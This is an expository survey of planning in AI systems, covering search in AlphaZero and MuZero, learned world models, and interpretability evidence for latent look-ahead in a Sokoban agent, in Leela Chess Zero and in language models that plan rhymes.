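To choose a move, a value network has to evaluate the position after each legal move, so the middle column already includes one move of look-ahead. Full search added another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. These gaps are smaller than the one in Go, but the Go and chess ratings come from different tournaments with different amounts of search, and frequent draws in chess narrow the rating gaps.

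In these programs, search chooses moves during play and also produces training data for the network. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses in MuZero. The study covered eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

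| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| To set training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training. Search in the final test added about 10 points overall, though it was crucial in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Even in training, deep search was often unnecessary. Agents that looked only two steps ahead while learning did reasonably well at Sokoban and Go.

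The final gain was small partly because the agents faced the same tasks they had trained on, so their policies had already learned most of what a search would find. Hamrick and colleagues also put agents trained on Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, into unfamiliar mazes. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

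This result qualifies the idea that a planner adapts at once when the world changes. The planner at the two doors adapts at once because it calculates all the way to the rooms. MuZero calculates only partway and relies on stored values for everything beyond. If those values are wrong in a new maze, an accurate model of the next few steps can only partly compensate for the error.

### Storing the search in a network

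AlphaZero's training turns the results of search into a policy. After each search, the visit shares become the target for the network's priors. In the pawn example, the priors were 80% for capture and 20% for retreat, while the visits were 40% and 60%. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the game's result, v is the predicted value, π is each move's share of the visits and p is its prior. If the network moves its priors all the way to 40% and 60%, the second part of the loss falls from about 1.05 to 0.67. From then on, the network prefers to retreat without running any simulations. This is amortised planning. The next search from a similar position also starts with better priors, so it can explore further and produce a better target.

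Sandmann and colleagues point out that a network trained this way can learn only from what the priors allow the search to find. If the network had given the retreat a prior of 1% and the capture's average had stayed at −0.2, the search would have followed the capture 16 times before trying the retreat once. Self-play programs therefore add random noise to the priors in the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gave low priors.

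Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a search a network can store. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates from the position and move. The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

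The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Like the model-free agent at the doors, the network chooses by a stored estimate for each move, but its estimates extend to positions outside its training data. It has no separate search, though its layers might look ahead internally, as Leela's appear to.

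The network is weaker than the version of Stockfish it was trained to copy, with a rating of 2,299 to Stockfish's 2,711 in the researchers' own tournament. Its Lichess rating against other programs was also 2,299, compared with 2,895 against people. The researchers suggest possible reasons for the gap between the two Lichess ratings: programs don't resign lost positions as people do, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

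The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimates had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so the network rated several winning moves almost equally. It could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes end up with a draw. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish pick the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's scores confirmed this. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes some help from search in won positions.

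A second weakness came more from the network's input than from the lack of search. The network receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, making the game a draw. The researchers added a check for moves that would cause an immediate repetition, but the network still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

A stored policy can also fail in rare positions. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which Leela's policy network rejects the winning move, often a sacrifice, after favouring it in earlier layers. When they ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move. The network would have learned the right move from this search, but such positions had probably never come up in training. In Leela's normal play, search corrects many of these mistakes.

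A rule change should make the difference between the two methods even clearer. If stalemate became a win, a programmer could update the rules in a search engine, and it would begin to find stalemates within its search depth. Ruoss and colleagues' network would keep treating stalemates as draws until someone retrained it on new estimates.

### Practising inside a model

A world model can also be useful during training. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn a model and plan with it from methods that use the model to train a policy faster. In the second kind, the agent takes simulated actions, receives simulated rewards and adjusts its policy as if they were real. Once trained, the policy can act without the model.

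Hamrick and colleagues call these two approaches decision-time planning and background planning. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a textbook definition of planning that covers both, because it includes any use of a model to produce or improve a policy. If planning is defined more narrowly as comparing predicted consequences, only the first approach still involves planning when the agent acts.

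Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system, on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of a robot arm's movements using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the robot starts with a picture of the goal. It considers many short sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. The model makes these predictions in its internal representation, so it doesn't have to generate a picture of each possible future.

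Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. A policy trained by reinforcement learning inside that model then obtained diamonds in the real game without having practised there. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. During play, the policy chooses each action directly, without simulating the alternatives.

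Hamrick and colleagues note that decision-time planning can adapt quickly to new situations, while background planning, like model-free learning, tends to fail on experience outside its training distribution. V-JEPA 2 can accept a new goal image without further training. A policy like Dreamer 4's would generally need more simulated practice to pursue a goal it hadn't trained for, but it doesn't have to run a search before each of 20,000 actions.

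In October 2026, Zhu described robotics researchers' recent "world-action models", which learn to predict future observations and generate actions together. Such a model can use foresight when it acts, but it plans only if it uses its predictions to compare possible actions.

### Why prediction errors limit look-ahead

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 steps of a prediction right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 37%. The model would need to be 99.9% accurate at each step to get all 50 steps right 95% of the time.

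Errors are rarely independent in practice. After one mistake, the model has to predict from a state that may never occur in reality, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. But many mistakes don't matter. A robot that wrongly predicts the colour of a cloth can still wipe up a spill. The 60% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small errors add up.

Search can make the problem worse because it picks the option with the highest predicted value, and that prediction may be highest because the model overestimated it. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the model's estimates miss by a typical amount of 1 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5. If an eleventh action is worth 6 and the model predicts this correctly, the planner will still choose one of the ten worse actions about four times in five.

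Hamrick and colleagues found a related failure in MuZero when they replaced its usual search with one that tried every action at each level, regardless of the prior probability the policy gave it. Performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. The likely cause was the value function, which was unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took. MuZero's normal search mostly avoids such actions. Even so, running the normal search with 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, left the agents' median score 4.7 points below the baseline.

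How far a model can usefully look ahead also depends on the task. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and its learned model still worked as well as AlphaZero's exact rules. In Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest this was because the model was less accurate there.

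One remedy is to search only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for the rest, as MuZero does. If each step is predicted with 99% accuracy, all five steps of a five-step prediction are right 95% of the time. Psychologists have proposed a similar account of human planning, in which people think ahead to some depth and then rely on habitual values. Kuperwajs and colleagues call this "plan-until-habit". In one experiment they review, people preferred to look less far ahead, or to update their plans less often, rather than make their calculations less precise.

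Planners can also allow for uncertainty in the world model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes methods that estimate a range of plausible models instead of just one. An action then has to do well across several of them, so a mistake in any one model is less likely to determine which action the planner chooses.

Frequent replanning, as in model predictive control, also helps, though *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it only a partial solution. Replanning updates the agent's information about where things are but leaves the model's errors in place. A kitchen robot whose model leaves out wind will see that the papers have moved, replan from their new position, and again predict that they will stay where they are.

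## Can a network learn to plan when it was not built to?

AlphaZero and MuZero plan because their developers wrote a search program and attached a network to it. A network without a search program might learn to plan within its activations if planning increased its reward. This latent planning is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a network with enough learned habits can make the same moves without planning. The best evidence for latent planning comes from chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

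### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. One careless push can make a level impossible to solve while many moves are still available, and a player who delivers the nearest box first will often block the others.

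Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, with a small penalty for every step. It had no copy of the rules and no search program, and it was not trained to predict the next state.

The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the grid and updates each set using those of the neighbouring squares. The version later researchers have studied most has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network's memory carries over from move to move, so it can continue a calculation it began earlier.

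The DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while three networks whose layouts imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four. Forcing the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level gave it no new information, but it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. On the hardest levels, a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

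Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour and did not try to identify the mechanism. Extra time can help a system for reasons other than search, so the gain from standing still did not establish whether the network was searching.

### Reading the plan

Six years later, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The definition doesn't require a separate world model.

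Because the network keeps separate numbers for each square, the researchers guessed that it would also store its plan square by square. They trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and chose among five answers: up, down, left, right and never. Each had just 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly solve the puzzle itself. Both probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw board.

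When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves work because two short searches can meet in the middle. With three options at each of eight steps, a search from one end covers 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences, while two four-step searches cover 2 × 3⁴ = 162.

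In some levels, the network planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the plan they read from its activations matched its later actions more and more closely.

A plan that a probe can read might still have no effect on behaviour. To find out, the researchers built 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box. Each level had a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The researchers changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as "never" and to mark the first square of the long route with the direction that leads along it. An attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with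 random weights.

| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Agent's route, random probe | Route of a box | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After a successful change, the probes could often read a new route in the activations, including squares the researchers had not changed. The timing also fits this account, since the plans became readable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

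### Walking in circles

Early in a level, a DRC agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) suspected that circling gave the network time to compute.

Several experiments supported this. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. These agents did more of their stalling by standing still, but stalled for about the same total time. The readable plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments in other levels.

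The extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too soon. A model-free agent had therefore learned from reward alone to give up time for more computation before an irreversible move.

But Taufeeque and colleagues also reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the usual sense. They could read box movements from its activations up to 50 steps ahead, but they found no sign that it kept several complete plans, gave each a value and chose the best. It might have been improving a single guess. Planning requires comparing alternatives, so this was a serious gap in the evidence that the network plans.

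### How a route grows and wins

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, partly filled the gap by examining the network's weights. The DRC has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the study found that 59 of them store the plan directly. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box to the right from that square. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

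The plan grows through small grids of weights, called kernels, which connect each square to its neighbours and are the same across the whole board:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent by activating the squares next to them. These are the ends of possible routes.
2. Other kernels extend a route. If "box right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right, where the push would leave the box. Mirror-image kernels extend routes backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it.
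3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop.
4. If two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The second step contains part of a world model, since it encodes where a box will be after a push. The network learned this in training even though it was not trained to predict anything about boxes. In the fourth step, the network compares routes. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

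This comparison is cruder than the one the planner makes at the two doors. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not measure a route's length or add up the penalties along it. Short routes usually win because they connect first. Suppose each end of a route grows by one square per tick. An eight-square route is complete after four ticks and a twelve-square route after six, so the shorter route has two ticks to suppress the longer one. The researchers used this weakness to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

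The DRC still fits the definition of planning, in a limited form. It predicts where pushes lead and discards routes that fail, and the remaining routes compete. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately. Knowing which kernels extended routes, they multiplied the strength of those kernels by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards then solved a 40 × 40 level.

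### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search, but its policy network can also choose moves in a single pass, without search. It is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess when played this way. Like the DRC, the network keeps separate activations for each square of the board.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether this single pass includes look-ahead. They count each player's turn as one move. In one of their puzzles, Leela plays White and moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

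From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller network could not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. The average effect was only 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

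The network also has to carry this information to the place where it chooses the first move. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads. In one head, Jenner and colleagues cut the single link from the third move's square to the first move's square. The log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

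Other heads link squares according to how a piece moves. "Knight heads", for example, link squares that are a knight's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's new square. In the example, this should hide the fact that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the most direct evidence that the network uses the consequences of a future move as well as the move itself. A probe could also identify the third move's destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

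These experiments followed only the best line of play, so they showed that Leela looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to longer lines and to alternative moves. Probes could detect information about moves as far ahead as the seventh (Leela's fourth), but with low accuracy at that distance. To test alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is what we would expect if Leela compared continuations, although the effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one best line.

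Cruz also found that the mechanism depends on the type of position. The head with the crucial link matters most when the opponent captures on the square where Leela has just moved, especially if checkmate follows. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. This looks more like a set of specialised routines than one general search procedure, though some of the routines work the same way at different depths. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

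### Finding the winning move and dropping it

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer of Leela's policy network gives the winning move the highest probability but the final output doesn't. To get move probabilities from each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the layer's activations to the part of the network that outputs moves.

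Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of its later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which excluded puzzles where it could not find the rest of the combination. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but in 68.3% Leela replaces it with a quiet move.

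Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions and found that look-ahead still works much as usual. The square of the third move had an unusually large effect, as before, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the final output gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the link between the squares of the third and first moves reduced that to 1.0%, so even this small probability depended largely on look-ahead.

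The solution usually disappears very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still on top just before the last processing step of the last layer. To find out what displaces it, the researchers measured how much each layer favours safe play. For every legal move m, they calculated Δc(m), the change it makes to a feature such as the safety of the player's own king. They then averaged these changes using the layer's move probabilities π(m):

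Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

Suppose one move improves king safety by 10 points and another reduces it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 30% and 70% scores 3 − 14 = −11, while a layer that reverses those probabilities scores 7 − 6 = +1. In Leela, the earlier layers tend to favor attacking moves, and the late layers shift towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then changed this preference directly. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the activations made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

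This is good evidence that learned caution causes many of the failures. But on the general set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So some of the 71.7% may come from making Leela more aggressive in puzzles that reward sacrifices, rather than from restoring anything that look-ahead had found.

Even so, forgotten puzzles show that a network can have a planning mechanism without acting on it. Look-ahead is only one of several influences on the network's output. In these puzzles, it raises the probability of the winning move, but a general preference for safety lowers that probability by more. The preference is useful in most games because giving away a queen is usually a mistake. In general play, the last layer raises the network's Elo rating from 1,670 to 2,268.

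Leela's value output, another part of the same network, rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. So a network may find the right move by looking ahead and still play another, which means a wrong move doesn't prove that it failed to find the right one. Researchers have reported similar gaps in language models. Several other Leela networks also forget solutions, although Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one.

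### Search as a teacher, selected puzzles and fixed rules

The DRC gives stronger evidence than Leela that planning can emerge without a planner. Leela's policy network learned to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the program, so its look-ahead may be a compressed form of that search. The DRC had no planner to imitate and learned only from reward.

The DRC's design did help. A push in Sokoban affects only nearby squares, which suits a network whose memory is laid out like the board. When Guez and colleagues used a similar network without that layout, it solved 74% of levels. But a grid-shaped memory may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a standard image-recognition network they trained on Sokoban.

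Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and that were hard for a weaker network, so their results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, compared with 47% of the puzzles before this filtering. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles.

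Bush and colleagues similarly changed the DRC's plans in specially built levels. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) redirected a box as intended only 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level, partly because the agent tended not to follow changes that would have trapped a box.

Both games also have fixed rules, which the networks learned during training. The DRC can adapt to a new layout, and Bush and colleagues showed examples of it changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared mid-level. This is like noticing that the corridors behind the two doors have been swapped. A new rule would be a harder test. If a pushed box slid until it hit something, the kernels that extend each route by one square would make the wrong prediction everywhere, and the agent would probably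 need retraining. Cruz proposes a similar experiment for Leela, using chess with slightly modified rules.

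## Do language models plan ahead before they write?

Leela and the DRC agent look ahead in games with fixed rules. A language model chooses words, and in pretraining it learns to predict them one token at a time. But the right prediction for the next token can depend on tokens that come later.

### Why the next word can depend on a later one

Take the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The next word is probably "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. Suppose there are only four possible endings:

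| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.6 |
| an auditor | 0.1 |
| a bookkeeper | 0.2 |
| a clerk | 0.1 |

The exact probability of the next word is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it, so "an" has a probability of 0.7 and "a" has 0.3. A network that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A network that ignores the nouns and relies on "a" being more common in English might give "a" 0.85 and "an" 0.15, for an average loss of 1.38. Training therefore favours networks whose choice of article reflects a noun they have not yet written.

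But a network can get the right probability without representing any nouns. It could learn from similar sentences that "an" often follows "financial records is", and so store the result of the sum, much as the model-free agent stores a value for each door. A model can also predict many words without looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen point out that it can predict "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" without knowing the capital.

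Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) make the general argument precise in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, scores each possible next token given the text so far. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score R, and the sequence's probability is proportional to e^R. Scoring whole sequences builds in lookahead, but turning the scores into probabilities requires summing e^R over every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens.

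Blondel and colleagues prove that each kind of model can be converted into the other without changing any probabilities. After the conversion, the score of a next token y, given the text so far s, is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here r is the token's own contribution to the sequence's score, and V is the value of everything that could follow it, calculated as the logarithm of the sum of e^q over all the tokens that could come next. In the example, suppose r is 0 for both articles, and e^q is 6 and 1 for the two nouns that can follow "an" and 2 and 1 for the two that can follow "a". Then V is log(6 + 1) = 1.95 after "an" and log(2 + 1) = 1.10 after "a". The exponentials of these values are 7 and 3, and dividing each by their sum gives the same probabilities as before, 0.7 and 0.3.

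The planner at the two doors does a version of this calculation when it works backwards from the rooms. One difference is that V adds up all the continuations, whereas a planner looks for the best one. If the exponentials were 4 for "an accountant", 3 for "a bookkeeper" and 3 for "a clerk", the model would be more likely to write "a" than "an", even though "an accountant" is the most likely single ending. Another difference is that, as with the door diaries, pretraining scores measure what people tend to write, not how well it would turn out.

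Reinforcement learning narrows the second gap. Blondel and colleagues show that the ideal result of training on rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, is also an energy-based model, whose score for a sequence includes the reward. The first token's score then reflects the rewards that its continuations could earn.

The proof treats a model as an unlimited table with a separate entry for every possible text. A real network has to approximate V with a fixed number of layers, using only the text so far. The researchers trained models small enough that they could calculate every sum, and both kinds reached the same minimum loss. But the equivalence does not account for errors in approximation or training. It shows that the best possible next-token predictor looks ahead, but not whether training produces anything close to it.

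### A path that training fails to find

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a simple task on which training fails to produce such a predictor. They distinguish this failure from a more familiar one, in which small errors accumulate over a long answer, as they do in a world model's long predictions. A model that accumulates errors may still have learned a good plan, and another program could help by checking its output and backtracking.

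Their own objection concerns teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct text up to the token it has to predict. Their task uses a star-shaped map in which several paths lead out from a centre and never meet. Each point has a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of links, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. A map with two paths might look like this:

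- 12 → 40 → 22 → 9
- 12 → 7 → 31 → 5

If the goal is 9, the answer is "12, 40, 22, 9". Working forwards from 12, the model would have to follow both paths to find out which one reaches 9. Working backwards is easier because only one link leads into each point, so 9 leads back to 22, and 22 leads back to 40.

Teacher forcing hides this solution in three steps:

1. When the network has to predict 22, it has already received "12, 40". Only one link leads out of 40, so the network can look up the answer without using the goal. It can find 9 from 22 in the same way.
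2. The network quickly learns this lookup, and the later points then have little more to teach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.
3. Only the choice of 40 still requires the network to trace the path back from the goal. It has to learn the whole chain of operations from that one token, and a partly correct chain earns nothing. If there are four steps and ten candidate operations for each, only one combination in 10,000 works.

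Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba network, which has a different design, on 200,000 maps. The networks learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new maps of the same shape they chose the right path about 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the networks almost always followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

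The networks were capable of the backward solution, since they did far better when the researchers trained them to write the path in reverse. Replacing the correct earlier points with dummy tokens, which removes the shortcut, also worked on some of the easier maps. But on most maps, the networks could not fit even the training data with this method.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novel may open with a conflict, reveal a backstory, and then use it to resolve the conflict. A model trained on correct prefixes could learn to write resolutions that fit the earlier chapters without learning to choose a backstory before writing the opening. They have not tested this.

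Blondel and colleagues reply that the failure comes from the difficulty of minimizing the objective, not from the objective itself. The two results are compatible, because a perfect next-token predictor would write 40, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's training did not produce one. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines the explanation and notes that training with dummy tokens did not work consistently. Blondel and colleagues cite it to support the view that such failures come from learning spurious patterns under weak supervision, and that better training could fix them.

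### Training on several tokens at once

One such change is multi-token prediction, which adds outputs to the network. During training, the network predicts the next several tokens at each position from the same text. When the finished model writes, it uses only the first output and produces one token at a time, as usual.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On maps with two paths of five points each, ordinary training left accuracy at 50% however much data they used. Training the network to predict two tokens at a time raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

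To explain why a single extra token helps so much, Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer network on paths of only three points. On these paths, the second token after the start is the goal, which is already in the question. Learning to predict that token trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then work backwards from the goal to the point that links to it, which is the point the network has to write next. They found the same attention pattern in an eight-layer network on larger maps.

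Multi-token training has benefits beyond blocking the shortcut. In a second task, the path branches at every intermediate point, so knowing the previous point no longer reveals the next one. Ordinary training began to work on this task, and improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. Huang and colleagues also tried Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and 3-SAT, in which the player looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

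| Tokens predicted at once in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain is huge in 3-SAT and modest in Countdown, so the training objective is probably not the main obstacle in every planning task.

Predicting further ahead can also damage a network's world model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how multi-token prediction affects what a simplified transformer learns about which points are adjacent and which are reachable. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show how the two can become confused. They trained a minimal model on the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, training on two steps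 at once also strengthened a link from A to D, which never appears in the data. A planner using such a model might choose the right destination but take a step the map doesn't allow. Zhong and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the network's predicted internal states to match the states it later reaches.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues raise the further concern that ordinary generation commits the model to one choice at every step and spends the same computation on easy and difficult tokens. They propose a training method called latent lookahead to address this.

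Most of these networks are small and trained on a single kind of puzzle. A large language model is trained on many kinds of text in which looking ahead helps, so it could behave quite differently. To find out, researchers have examined the activations of trained models, often while the models write poetry.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end with the right sound. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

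In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the second strategy in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it produced this line, they broke the network's activations down into features, components that each respond to a recognisable concept.

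Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In the original line, the "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

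The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

This comes close to planning in the full sense, because the network represented two possible endings and one of them then shaped the line. The experiment doesn't show how the network compared the two, or whether it worked out a line for each. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence comes from a few examples in a closed model, which outside researchers cannot examine.

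### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyme experiment into a general definition. A language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

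Decoding a future word is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes "0, 2, 4, 6", which has no need to plan. The paper's definition of planning is still looser than choosing between predicted consequences, because the model doesn't have to consider more than one word.

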